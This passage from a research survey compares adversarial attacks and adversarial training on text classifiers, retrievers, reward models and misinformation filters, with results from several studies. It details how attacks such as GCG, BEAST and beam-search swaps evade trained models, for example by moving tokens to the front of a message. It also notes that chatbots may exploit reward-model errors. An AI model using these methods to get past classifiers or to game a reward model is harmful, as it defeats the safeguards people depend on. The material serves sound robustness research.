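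HotFlip and GCG rely on the slope of the loss between one token and another, where no text exists. Two models can therefore agree on every text and still have different slopes. If the target's slopes are useless for guiding a search but the surrogate's are reliable, a search on the surrogate can find strings that fool both models. However, real models agree only roughly, and adversarial training may remove errors the target shared with the surrogate.

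### Overfitting to a one-step attack

The clearest case of training that defeats only its own attack also comes from images. The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full permitted amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes far less computation than multi-step projected gradient descent. Mądry and colleagues found that, when the perturbation limit ε was large, models trained on FGSM overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produces and had no robustness against the multi-step attack.

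Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that small changes in training can greatly affect how well a model resists a stronger attack. On CIFAR-10, a model trained with plain FGSM classified 85.18% of clean images correctly and 0.00% under a 50-step attack with ten restarts. When each FGSM step began from a random point in the permitted range, accuracy under the same attack was 44.01%, compared with 50.69% for a model trained on a seven-step attack. Shortening the plain FGSM model's training raised its accuracy to 38.86%, but doubling the step size in the random-start version reduced its accuracy to 0.00%. Wong and colleagues named this collapse "catastrophic overfitting".

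*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) defines catastrophic overfitting as a sudden rise in accuracy against the training attack together with a sudden fall against a stronger one. In the paper's FGSM run, this happened around the 13th pass through the data. Accuracy against FGSM also rose on unseen test images, so the model had overfitted to the attack rather than to the training images. Someone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have missed the loss of robustness.

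Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also found that, after the collapse, a new region of errors had formed partway along the direction in which FGSM moves. Small steps in that direction fooled the model, but the full step went past the region to a point the model classified correctly. With another one-step attack, DF∞-1, the attack instead began to return changes too small to matter. They reviewed several explanations of why the collapse starts and regarded the cause as unresolved.

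Longer inner searches seem to avoid the problem. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports that FGSM training collapsed around the 30th pass and a variant called FAST-FGSM around the 180th, while training on a seven-step attack stayed stable. In text, Ebrahimi and colleagues made training examples by computing one gradient and applying all the best-ranked flips together, which resembles FGSM. Howe and colleagues ran GCG for 8 to 64 steps, which is more like multi-step training. The comparison is loose because a token can't be partly swapped, so the region that FGSM steps over has no exact counterpart in text.

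### Training examples that share a recognisable form

A model can also learn what attacked inputs look like, and GCG's suffixes make this easy. Jain and colleagues set a perplexity filter just loose enough to pass every harmful request in their dataset before any suffix was added. With GCG's suffixes added, at most 1% of the prompts got through on any of five chat models, though the filter also rejected about one in ten ordinary requests. If one simple statistic can identify nearly every attacked prompt, training can use it too. A chat model might learn to refuse whenever a request ends in gibberish. That would stop GCG but do little against BEAST, whose suffixes consist of likelier tokens.

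Changing GCG to favor more natural text doesn't easily solve this. Jain and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text to GCG's loss. As they raised the penalty, the attack's success fell quickly, until the suffix worked no better than no suffix at all. A training loop built on GCG may therefore be unable to produce fluent adversarial strings, even where they exist in S.

A classifier could instead learn a rule about position, such as giving little weight to the last few tokens of a message. That rule would protect it against any attack confined to the suffix, including beam search and transferred examples, but would fail if the attacker moved the tokens to the front. The results of Howe and colleagues fit this explanation, though they don't establish it. To test whether a chat model has learned a rule about gibberish, one can attach meaningless tokens to harmless requests. If refusals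 rise sharply, the model is reacting to the meaningless tokens.

Jain and colleagues also tried training on harmful prompts written by people, because GCG's strings took too much compute to generate. GCG still succeeded 95% of the time against the best resulting model, compared with 96% before. This is weak evidence about robustness transfer, because the training had barely taught the model to refuse harmful requests. It still complied with 89% of those that carried no attack.

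### The case for carry-over

The opposing argument is that a strong enough training attack leaves little for other attacks to find. Mądry and colleagues looked for signs of a large gap by starting projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around individual images. The runs ended far apart but reached very similar losses, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses. If so, g is small, and the inequality above guarantees protection against every attack of that kind. They expected transferred examples to be weaker still, because the attacker knows less about the target model.

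Their results fit the conjecture. A model trained to read handwritten digits was 89.3% accurate under the strongest white-box attack they tried, and at least 95.4% accurate under every transferred attack. Athalye and colleagues later attacked the CIFAR-10 version of this defence and could not disprove its claims. Training against a strong attack may work this well because the model can't defeat the attack with a shortcut and has to rely on features of the input that the attacker can't easily change, which also help against weaker searches.

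By the same logic, protection should carry over poorly from weak attacks to strong ones. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on random suffixes and then tested them with GCG. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, and the training helped larger models less.

It is less clear that any text attack is strong enough to fill the role that projected gradient descent has for images. The searches that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested missed most known solutions. GCG is better, but it too can test only a tiny fraction of the possible strings. GCG may also break more emails than BEAST overall and still miss some that BEAST breaks, so a higher success rate doesn't guarantee that training on GCG covers everything BEAST can find.

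### What each account predicts

If an engineer adversarially trains a model against GCG until GCG rarely succeeds, the explanations lead to different expectations for further attacks under the same rules.

| Explanation of GCG's low success rate | Much longer GCG run | BEAST | GCG strings from a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gradients are masked | Little gain | Succeeds | Often succeed |
| The model overfitted to a short search | Succeeds | May succeed | May succeed |
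| The model recognises gibberish | Little gain | Succeeds | Fail |
| GCG was strong enough to remove most errors | Little gain | Rarely succeeds | Rarely succeed |

These are expectations from the reasoning above, and a real model may fit more than one row. A success for BEAST alone doesn't show whether the model has masked gradients or has learned to react to gibberish, since we would expect it in either case. Testing strings made with GCG on a surrogate can distinguish the two, because these strings look like the training examples but were made without the target's gradients. If they succeed where GCG on the target fails, masking is the better explanation. If they fail while BEAST succeeds, the model has probably learned to recognise how such strings look.

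## Does training on gradient-guided token swaps hold against beam search?

The research results look contradictory. Classifiers trained against GCG also became much harder to fool with BEAST, a beam search that writes a suffix token by token. But scoring models trained on HotFlip swaps still failed in most cases when a beam search made the same kind of swap. The tests differ greatly in how hard the attacker searched, which probably explains more of the disagreement than beam search itself does.

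### Classifiers trained against GCG and tested with BEAST

Howe and colleagues ran their GCG training loop on the open models Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 7 billion). Within five rounds, GCG's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved.

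Howe and colleagues then attacked the trained models with BEAST. The attack added 25 tokens and kept seven candidates per round, and a small model from the same family proposed the tokens. They highlight the results for Pythia on spam and for Qwen2.5 on Harmless, where the model decides which of two chatbot conversations is less harmful. BEAST's success rate fell at every model size, roughly in proportion to GCG's, and showed no sign of levelling off as training continued. Large and small models benefited equally from this carry-over. The results are plotted without percentages, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with other studies.

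Howe and colleagues acknowledge that BEAST was the weaker attack in this test. At its full training strength, GCG took 64 steps and tested 128 suffixes at each, or 8,192 per input. BEAST scored 49 candidates in each of 25 rounds, or about 1,200, because they chose low settings to make it faster. BEAST's longer suffix should have helped it, however, so the experiment changed the search method, suffix length, token source and amount of computation at once.

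A rough calculation shows how much a longer BEAST run might matter. For models without adversarial training, Howe and colleagues describe the success rate ρ of an attack that uses an amount of computation κ by

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\ =\ a\,\log_{10}\kappa+b,$$

where a and b are constants that depend on the model, the task and the attack. Multiplying the computation by c multiplies the odds of success, ρ/(1 − ρ), by c^a. Suppose BEAST succeeds on 5% of inputs and the attacker can afford seven times as much computation. If a is 0.5, the success rate rises to about 12%, and if a is 1, it rises to about 27%. These values of a are only illustrations, and the relation may not have the same form after adversarial training.

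The falling curves also don't show that the attacker gained an advantage when both sides doubled their computation, even when the attack was GCG itself. That advantage was larger when the training had not included the attack or the placement of its tokens. Training against GCG did make the model more robust to BEAST, but less so than to GCG for the same amount of computation.

The BEAST result doesn't rule out that the classifiers had merely learned to recognise gibberish. Fluent suffixes should fool a classifier that relies on this shortcut, but BEAST's suffixes were not very fluent in this experiment. The model that proposed tokens for Pythia had only 14 million parameters, and Howe and colleagues did not need readable text. One of their attacked examples ends "They say you're too moronic.Ilai Sander Koelcomosevski-gun". A classifier that had learned to ignore strange endings could therefore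 have resisted both attacks.

### Random suffixes, longer searches and moved tokens

In another test, Howe and colleagues varied only the amount of computation, using 128 steps of GCG to attack models trained on GCG searches of up to 64 steps. The protection held at every model size, so the models had not just learned to defeat a search that stopped early. However, doubling the steps is a small increase compared with what an attacker could do by running a search overnight.

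Howe and colleagues trained some models on random suffixes, which lets us compare search methods alone. The random attack and GCG both added ten tokens to the end of the message, so they differed only in how they chose those tokens. In training, the random attack drew up to 1,024 suffixes per input at first and up to 2,048 later. GCG still fooled many of the small models after this training, and the larger models gained less from it. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models rely on simple cues, such as an unexpected ending, and can learn these from any odd suffix. Larger models may already have learned what they can from random suffixes, in which case they would need examples from a better search.

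Together with the BEAST result, this fits the expectation that protection carries over more easily from strong attacks to weak ones than from weak to strong. It doesn't show whether training against one strong attack protects against another that searches differently.

Another test changed the perturbation set by moving the attack tokens, but still used GCG to search for them. Larger models resisted the attack better than smaller ones when the tokens were 90% of the way through a spam message, but no model resisted it reliably when they were at the start. Task difficulty also mattered. With tokens at the 90% point, the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) stayed protected on spam but not on the harder task of comparing conversations. Howe and colleagues used only one random seed for the test with tokens at the start, because changing the first tokens forces the model to recompute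 everything after them.

Moving the adversarial tokens from the end of the message to the start did far more damage to these classifiers than BEAST did. An engineer who had tested only suffixes, even with several different searches, would have missed this weakness.

### Scoring models trained on single swaps

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found the opposite in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They trained three kinds of model that score text. A retriever searches a large collection for passages relevant to a query. A reranker processes the query together with each of the best candidates and improves their order. A reward model scores a chatbot's response to a prompt, and developers use such scores to train chatbots.

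Checking whether an attack on these models succeeded doesn't require a judge. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage and succeeds if it ranks first, or edits a response that people rejected and succeeds if it outscores the one they preferred. The reward-model test used 100 prompts, each with three rejected responses. Before any edits, every model in the test scored the preferred response above all three.

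For adversarial training, Tamber and colleagues took each text x, made an altered version x′ with a single step of HotFlip, and added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}\ =\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\ +\ w\,\max\bigl(0,\ s(x')-s(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here s is the score and w sets the strength of the adversarial training. If an edit raises a passage's score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25w. If the edit lowers the score, there is no penalty. This trains the model not to give a text a higher score after one gradient-guided edit.

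The test was much harder than the training. Beam search kept 16 candidates, made 16 altered versions of each, scored all 256 and kept the best 16 for the next step. It could continue for 512 steps, which amounts to about 131,000 scored texts for each attacked passage or response. To propose edits, it used one of three methods:

- HotFlip swaps, which use the model's gradients.
- Masked-model swaps, in which another language model hides a word and suggests replacements that fit the context.
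- Character and word edits, such as inserting a letter or deleting a word.

The table gives the success rates before and after HotFlip training of medium strength, with the average number of steps in brackets.

| Model | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Character and word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% (16) → 100% (18) | 100% (34) → 100% (35) | 99.7% (63) → 99.7% (66) |
| Reranker | 97.9% (62) → 88.3% (178) | 93.8% (88) → 91.4% (111) | 94.2% (122) → 85.2% (202) |
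| Reward model | 95.3% (94) → 68.3% (258) | 99.3% (49) → 97.0% (76) | 93.3% (98) → 73.7% (226) |

The reward model gained the most. HotFlip's success rate fell by 27 percentage points, but the search still broke more than two-thirds of the responses. The retriever gained almost nothing, since every HotFlip attack still succeeded and took only about two more steps.

Tamber and colleagues count each failed attack as 512 steps, so failures raise the average. For the trained reward model, 31.7% of attacks failed, contributing about 162 of the 258 average steps. Successful attacks averaged about 140 steps, compared with 73 for the untrained model. Training therefore roughly doubled the length of a successful attack, less than the rise in the overall average from 94 to 258 suggests.

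Stronger training helped the reward model further. With a penalty weight 32 times higher, HotFlip succeeded on 42.0% of responses, and character and word edits on 30.3%, but masked-model swaps still succeeded on 89.7%. The reward model's average accuracy at predicting people's preferences fell only slightly, from 63.3% without adversarial training to 62.8%. Doubling the weight did not protect the reranker further against HotFlip, and the retriever still failed every time at four times the weight.

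Differences between reward models without adversarial training can be just as large. Tamber and colleagues ran the same attacks on three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models built from 26 million pairs of preferred and rejected responses. As far as they know, these models had no adversarial training. HotFlip succeeded on 86.3% of responses with the 1-billion-parameter model, 68.3% with the 3-billion-parameter model and 88.0% with the 8-billion-parameter model. It also succeeded on 68.3% with the 3-billion-parameter model that Tamber and colleagues had trained on HotFlip swaps. A success rate of 68.3% is therefore weak evidence of adversarial training unless one also knows the same model's rate without it.

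### Separating the search from the edits

Every attack in that table uses beam search, so the search can't explain differences across a row. Adversarial training protected the reward model much more against HotFlip than against masked-model swaps. The likely reason is that another model proposed the masked-model swaps, and they seldom resembled the swaps used in training.

Some of the masked-model successes may not be errors, because hundreds of swaps can rewrite a text, and words that fit the context can change its meaning. In one example, the query is whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the irrelevant passage is about trees. After 113 swaps, the second half describes rats that crave coffee. The passage still doesn't answer the question, but it is closer to the topic. In another example, a rejected response gives instructions for producing offensive content. After 195 swaps, it ends with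 a garbled warning that such content is illegal, which arguably makes it a better response.

Tamber and colleagues note that, in tests with a single edit, small score increases after masked-model swaps may be legitimate. This concern should grow with the number of edits, although the researchers do not measure how many long attacks changed the right answer. HotFlip attacks can also change the meaning of a text, but they tend to produce nonsense. The 97.0% for masked-model swaps is therefore probably a less reliable measure of errors than the 68.3% for HotFlip.

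The HotFlip column keeps the type of edit fixed but does not isolate the effect of beam search, because the training examples came from one step and the test allowed up to 512. The test therefore changed the search and also let the attacker reach texts far outside what one step could produce. Isolating the effect of beam search would require comparing it with a greedy search that used the same swaps, the same maximum number of edits and the same number of scored texts. Tamber and colleagues don't report such a search.

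They do report how much the size of the beam search matters. This test used character and word edits, and compared an ordinary retriever with one strongly trained against those edits.

| Beam search | Texts scored, at most | Ordinary retriever | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 candidates, 8 versions of each, 128 steps | 8,192 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| 16 candidates, 16 versions of each, 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

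Under the smaller search, training seems to have removed nearly all of the risk. But when the search scored 16 times as many texts, the attack succeeded more than three-quarters of the time. Both tests used beam search and the same types of edit, so those can't explain the difference. The larger search also allowed four times as many steps, so it could move further from the original passage. The experiment can't separate the effect of scoring more texts from that of making more edits.

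The result shows that a low success rate can be misleading, since a reader given only the 9.3% figure would think the trained retriever was nearly secure. It doesn't show that HotFlip training would look equally good under a small budget, because the retrievers had trained on a different kind of edit.

### Inserted sentences and combined training

Attackers can insert new text as well as swap tokens. Tamber and colleagues added an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage or preferred response and counted a success whenever the score went up. HotFlip training barely changed the success rate, which went from 31.2% to 30.2% for the retriever, from 21.1% to 21.8% for the reranker and from 2.33% to 2.04% for the reward model. When they inserted the query itself into irrelevant passages, the retriever ranked the altered passage first 4.31% of the time before HotFlip training and 3.74% after.

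Training on inserted text reduced the success of inserted sentences against the reranker to 0.20%, but the success of HotFlip's token swaps rose slightly, from 97.9% to 100%. As when Howe and colleagues moved tokens to the start of a message, the attacker used a kind of change that training had not covered and did not need an elaborate search.

Tamber and colleagues then combined four kinds of training: HotFlip swaps, character and word edits, inserted text, and small disturbances to the embeddings. HotFlip succeeded 64.7% of the time against the reward model with combined training, slightly less than the 68.3% against the one trained on HotFlip alone. Inserted sentences succeeded against the combined model only 0.03% of the time, but masked-model swaps still succeeded on 97.0% of responses. The reranker resisted HotFlip better when trained on HotFlip alone, with 88.3% of passages successfully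 attacked, compared with 94.5% after combined training. HotFlip still succeeded every time against the retriever with combined training, but it needed an average of 24 steps instead of 16.

Training a chatbot with a reward model involves a different kind of search, in which the chatbot learns to write responses that score well and may find some that exploit errors in the scoring. Tamber and colleagues trained two chatbots from the same 8-billion-parameter model, the first with an ordinary reward model and the second with a reward model that had undergone combined training at medium strength. A language model acting as judge preferred the second chatbot in 46.3% of comparisons and the first in 42.6%, and the rest were ties. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. These small but statistically significant gains suggest that the protection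 has some value outside token attacks, although it is unknown how much of it came from the HotFlip swaps.

### Training on hidden representations

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's hidden representations instead of searching over tokens, so its protection might depend less on the attacker's algorithm. He and colleagues tested this method on classifiers, along with their own compressed version of it and a shorter run of the GCG training loop that Howe and colleagues had used. They attacked 100 inputs per task with two searches, each of which added ten tokens to the end of the input. GCG ran for ten steps, and a random search tried up to 500 suffixes.

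Each cell of the table gives GCG's success rate, followed by that of the random search.

| Model and task | No adversarial training | GCG training loop | Latent training | Compressed latent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, film reviews | 97% / 93% | 58% / 8% | 2% / 0% | 15% / 5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, film reviews | 99% / 98% | 35% / 7% | 10% / 6% | 26% / 38% |
| Pythia-1.4B, film reviews | 97% / 73% | 19% / 5% | 14% / 1% | 33% / 14% |
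| Pythia-1.4B, spam | 96% / 55% | 11% / 3% | 29% / 11% | 8% / 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B, matching passwords | 92% / 92% | 4% / 0% | 88% / 51% | 52% / 52% |

On film reviews, latent training protected the models against GCG better than training on GCG's own strings. The GCG training ran for only four to seven rounds, and He and colleagues note that more rounds might improve it. When the task was to check whether two passwords match, the GCG training protected better, and latent training left the model almost as vulnerable to GCG as before. The inputs for this task are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so adding ten tokens changes them much more than it changes a film review. He and colleagues suggest that latent training protects poorly against suffixes about as long as the prompt.

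With compressed training, Qwen-2.5-3B was fooled by GCG on 26% of inputs and by random search on 38%, under the same rules. At least 12 of every 100 inputs therefore had a successful suffix that GCG missed, although GCG tested up to 1,280 suffixes, compared with 500 for random search. An engineer who tested this model only with GCG would have underestimated its weakness. He and colleagues suggest that the random suffixes exploited a bias towards calling negative reviews positive, which GCG did not fully expose.

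The compressed method freezes the classifier and trains a small correction to the hidden representations of its last tokens. He and colleagues prove a bound on what an attack can do if this correction works well. Suppose it restores the representation of every token in a window at the end of the text to within a distance ε of its undisturbed value. Then for any attack confined to that window, the output of the next attention layer at the last token, written o before the attack and ô after it, satisfies

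$$\lVert \hat{o}-o\rVert\ \le\ C\,\varepsilon,$$

where C depends on the model's weights and the length of the window. The bound doesn't mention a search, so it applies to suffixes from beam search as well as GCG. But it assumes that the correction is accurate for whatever suffix the attacker chooses, and training checks this only for the disturbances that its own gradient steps find.

Correcting only the last token still lets earlier attack tokens affect the output, because the last token draws information from them. In tests on Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction window covered one token and 26% of the time when it covered 20.

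He and colleagues limited their main tests to suffixes. They describe their results for tokens at the start or in the middle of a text as preliminary, and report that a correction at the end can still help in those cases. Neither of their two attacks is a beam search. They excluded methods in which another language model rewrites the whole input, because those methods follow looser rules. They made every test attack directly on the trained model and used a slimmed-down copy only to supply disturbances during training, so their results don't show how the classifiers would handle strings made on a surrogate.

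### Why the results differ

Put side by side, the tests involve very different amounts of searching.

| Study | Attack in training | Attack in the test | Texts scored in the test, per input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howe and colleagues | GCG, up to 64 steps | BEAST | About 1,200 | Protection carried over at every size |
| Howe and colleagues | Random suffixes | GCG, 128 steps | Up to 16,384 | Some protection, mainly for small models |
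| Tamber and colleagues | HotFlip, one step | HotFlip with beam search | Up to 131,072 | 95.3% to 68.3% for the reward model, no change for the retriever |
| He and colleagues | Eight gradient steps on hidden representations | GCG, 10 steps | Up to 1,280 | Success rates from 2% to 88% after full latent training |

The counts come from the attack settings, and a text scored by one model is not equivalent to a text scored by another, but the differences are large. BEAST scored about a seventh as many texts as GCG had in the last rounds of training, whereas the beam search against the reward model scored up to 131,000 texts after training that used a single step. These results would be expected if the strength of the test relative to the training determines how well protection carries over. This is an inference from separate studies, none of which varied the two strengths together.

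The quality of the training attack also has its own effect on protection. He and colleagues varied it by removing neurons from the copy of Pythia-1.4B that generated the training disturbances. On film reviews, GCG succeeded on 26% of inputs after training with the full copy, 33% with a carefully chosen 25% of the neurons removed, and 89% with 50% removed. Removing 25% at random made the training almost useless, and GCG succeeded on 95%. Disturbances from a damaged copy apparently did little harm to the full model, so it learned little from them. A more faithful copy does not always protect better, however, since on spam, removing 25% of the neurons lowered GCG's success rate from 26% to 8%.

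Single-step HotFlip training may have a similar weakness, because training on one edit at a time does little to prepare the model for combinations of edits. This would fit the reward model's 68.3%, but the experiments don't establish it, because Tamber and colleagues did not compare single-step training with training on longer searches.

Strength and budget can't explain everything either. The retriever, reranker and reward model all had single-step training and faced the same beam search, yet HotFlip's success rate fell by 0 percentage points on the retriever, 10 on the reranker and 27 on the reward model. Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness. The reward model was the largest of the three, with 3 billion parameters, compared with about 110 million for the retriever. But the models also differ in design,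 task and strength of training, so size is only one possible reason.

How much beam search by itself adds to an attack is still unknown for models trained against HotFlip or GCG. Yoo and colleagues measured the gain from a wider beam only on ordinary classifiers, and the early HotFlip experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues changed other things along with the beam width. A future study could compare greedy search and beam search directly on the checkpoints that Howe and colleagues saved during training, using the same rules and the same number of scored texts for both.

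## What do studies of word and variable-name substitution show?

HotFlip and GCG can swap in any token, and the result is often gibberish. Many other attacks allow only swaps that keep the meaning, such as replacing a word in a film review with a synonym or renaming a variable in a program. When researchers trained a model against one such attack and then tested it with beam search over the same set of allowed swaps, part of the protection remained. Some of the more favourable results come from tests in which the attacker could not adapt to the training.

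### How the constraint on meaning narrows the perturbation set

A synonym attack starts from a list of candidate replacements for each word. If a text has N words with M candidates each, then, as Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, point out, the number of altered versions is

$$(M+1)^N-1.$$

The 1 added to M counts the option of leaving a word unchanged, and the 1 subtracted at the end excludes the original text. A 20-word review with 50 candidates per word has about 1.4 × 10³⁴ altered versions.

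Most attacks add further rules. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, let the attacker change at most 30% of the words, which is six words in this review. That leaves

$$\sum_{j=1}^{6}\binom{20}{j}\,50^{\,j}\ \approx\ 6.1\times 10^{14}$$

versions. They also compared each version with the original using a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, and rejected it if the similarity fell below 0.84. Other attacks require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one. The perturbation set is now far smaller than GCG's, but an attack still can't search all of it. Formento and colleagues allowed one query per word and candidate, or 1,000 queries for this review.

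The limits placed on an attack strongly affect its measured success rate. Formento and colleagues attacked film reviews with TextFooler, a greedy synonym attack. With one candidate substitute per word, it fooled an ordinary BERT classifier on 12.47% of reviews and an adversarially trained one on 12.35%, so the training seemed to give almost no protection. With 50 candidates per word, the rates were 83.95% and 54.08%, respectively.

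Substitutions in program code can preserve the program's behavior exactly. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) requires an altered program to have correct syntax and to do exactly what the original does. Renaming a variable meets both requirements if the attacker changes every occurrence and avoids names already in use. A function with eight variables and 30 candidate names for each has at most about 850 billion renamed versions.

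Du and colleagues found that renaming worked best on variables inside "for" and "if" statements. Their attack, BeamAttack, therefore groups variables by the type of statement they appear in, starts with the most promising group and runs a beam search. It succeeded more often than an earlier attack, ALERT, and needed fewer queries. Zhu and colleagues' synonym attack is a different method with the same name.

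### A2T and BeamAttack: results from 2021 to 2023

By 2021, most studies that trained language models on altered text had tested them only against the attack used in training. Yoo and Qi wanted to test whether such training also protected models against other attacks, and they needed a faster attack to do so. Their attack, A2T, computes one gradient to rank the words by their influence on the loss, then replaces them with synonyms in that order. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, while TextFooler took 17,268.

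Before each round of adversarial training, they collected successful attacks equal in number to 20% of the training set. When A2T failed on a text, they skipped it and attacked another. In a loop like this, the model can't train on an error that the greedy search misses, as in the earlier example with swaps p, q and r.

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, on four datasets and then tested the trained models with four other word-substitution attacks, none of which used beam search. The attacks' success rates fell in all but five cases. Two of the attacks used different sources of replacement words, and one of these also used particle swarm search, which keeps a population of altered texts and moves each towards the best ones found so far.

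Later tests of A2T were less encouraging. On short film reviews, Formento and colleagues found that TextFooler changed 84.10% of an A2T-trained BERT's correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 83.95% for ordinary BERT. For the synonym attack PWWS, the figures were 79.26% and 75.35%. Yoo and Qi had set strict limits on the swaps in A2T, so looser attacks may have used words that the training never covered. The two studies also used different datasets and settings, which could explain part of the disagreement.

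In 2023, Zhu and colleagues added 1,000 reviews altered by their beam search to the training data of a small neural network that classified film reviews. They then ran the same attack on the retrained model.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.87% | 99.75% |
| Share of words changed | 8.20% | 8.67% |
| Queries per review | 563 | 606 |
| Accuracy on unaltered reviews | 80.4% | 83.3% |

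Zhu and colleagues conclude that the retraining improved robustness, because the attacker had to change more words and send more queries. But the increases are tiny. In a 20-word review, the attacker would have to change 1.73 words on average, up from 1.64. The retraining improved ordinary accuracy more than robustness, even though the test used the same attack that had produced the training examples.

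### SemRoDe: the same swaps with a different search

Formento and colleagues designed SemRoDe to make a classifier represent original and altered texts alike. They ran TextFooler once on 10% of the training texts and then trained the model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}\ =\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D(H_{\text{original}},\,H_{\text{altered}}).$$

Here H is the model's hidden representations of a group of texts, and D is roughly the squared distance between the two groups' average representations. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

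TextFooler removes each word in turn to see how much the model's confidence drops, then replaces the most important words first. Formento and colleagues suspected that the trained model might have learned to detect this order, so they attacked it with other search methods. The table gives attack success rates on film reviews for ordinary BERT, BERT trained on TextFooler examples in the standard way, and BERT trained with SemRoDe.

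| Search used in the test | Ordinary | Standard training | SemRoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, important words first (as in training) | 83.95% | 78.80% | 54.55% |
| Particle swarm | 84.30% | 70.16% | 55.12% |
| Beam search | 81.99% | 72.49% | 67.21% |
| Plain greedy | 88.22% | 85.31% | 68.14% |

The top row comes from separate tests in which the models had slightly different accuracy on unaltered reviews, so small differences between it and the other rows mean little.

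SemRoDe lowered the success rate of the search used in training by 29 percentage points and that of beam search by 15, about half as much. It reduced the success rate of particle swarm search by nearly as much as that of the training search. Standard training lowered the success rate of plain greedy search by only 3 points. Formento and colleagues conclude that examples from one search may be too uniform, and suggest training on swaps in more varied positions and orders.

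Each figure comes from one run on 500 reviews, of which the models classified about 430 correctly before the attack. Chance alone could move a rate by four or five percentage points, so the results don't show whether beam search or plain greedy search is more effective against the SemRoDe model. The gap between 54.55% and 67.21% is too large to be explained by chance in the sample of reviews.

Beam search did worse than greedy search against all three models, although a wider beam normally helps. A query limit could explain this, since a wider beam uses up queries faster. If so, beam search with a higher limit might succeed more than 67.21% of the time.

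Formento and colleagues also kept the greedy search and changed the source of the replacement words. TextFooler and PWWS propose almost entirely different replacements, with an average overlap of 1.6% per word. But training on TextFooler's swaps still cut PWWS's success rate from 75.35% to 55.94% on BERT and from 73.21% to 41.67% on RoBERTa, so the models had evidently learned more than a list of words to ignore. SemRoDe also lowered the success rate of a HotFlip-style attack, which used gradients to find word swaps, from 35.8% to 21.4%.

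### Beam search against a trained misinformation classifier

*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, June 2025) extended the attack by Zhu and colleagues so that it could also delete words or leave them unchanged. The paper tested the extended attack on classifiers for five tasks, including an adversarially trained RoBERTa. The table compares this attack with BERT-ATTACK, which uses greedy search, on the adversarially trained model. Similarity is an automatic estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the original meaning remains.

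| Task | Greedy: success | Greedy: queries | Beam: success | Beam: queries | Beam: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased news | 67% | 1,782 | 100% | 4,597 | 0.72 |
| Propaganda | 32% | 118 | 97% | 10,287 | 0.55 |
| Fact checking | 79% | 164 | 100% | 499 | 0.84 |
| Rumours | 41% | 952 | 87% | 15,458 | 0.69 |
| Covid-19 claims | 68% | 198 | 100% | 6,491 | 0.72 |

On the propaganda task, the greedy attack fooled ordinary BERT 70% of the time and the adversarially trained RoBERTa 32% of the time. Beam search fooled BERT 98% of the time and RoBERTa 97% of the time, so testing with only the greedy attack might have made the training seem much more effective. These figures don't isolate the effect of training, because Fazla and colleagues did not include an ordinary RoBERTa. They also don't name the attack used in training, so the results are weak evidence about whether robustness to any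 particular attack transfers to others. The beam search also had more freedom than the greedy attack because it could delete words.

The defence may still have made the attack need more queries. With the same beam settings, the propaganda attack took about 1,370 queries per text on BERT and 10,290 on the trained RoBERTa. The difference could matter if a platform limits how many test posts an account may send, but it matters much less to an attacker who can run the classifier on their own machine.

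The number of queries an attack needs also depends on what the attacker wants. Fazla and colleagues varied the beam width on 30 propaganda texts. A beam of width 10 fooled the trained RoBERTa on 28 of them with about 530 queries each, and a beam of width 20 fooled it on all 30 with about 1,330. Widening the beam to 100 raised the number of queries to 16,500 and the similarity from 0.56 to 0.63. Most of the extra queries therefore went toward better wording. An attacker who only wanted to get past the filter could have succeeded nearly as often with about a twentieth of the 10,290 queries.

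Attackers have more reason to limit the number of words they change, because each change makes the text more likely to lose the meaning they wanted to get past the filter.

### When a swap changes the correct answer

Fazla and colleagues first built their attack for a competition, in which human raters judged a sample of the altered texts. The raters found that only 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it, and 30% were nonsense. All the sampled texts came from the fact-checking task, and 96% of them targeted the adversarially trained RoBERTa. The automatic similarity score for that task was 0.84, the highest among the five tasks, so the score was a poor guide to meaning.

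In one example, the attack changed "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" to "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". The new sentence no longer makes the claim the classifier was supposed to check, so the original label doesn't apply. The label can stay the same when the meaning changes, though, because one false claim can turn into another. If we count only texts that still make sense and have the same correct label as the original, the share of real errors in the rated sample is between 7% and 70%.

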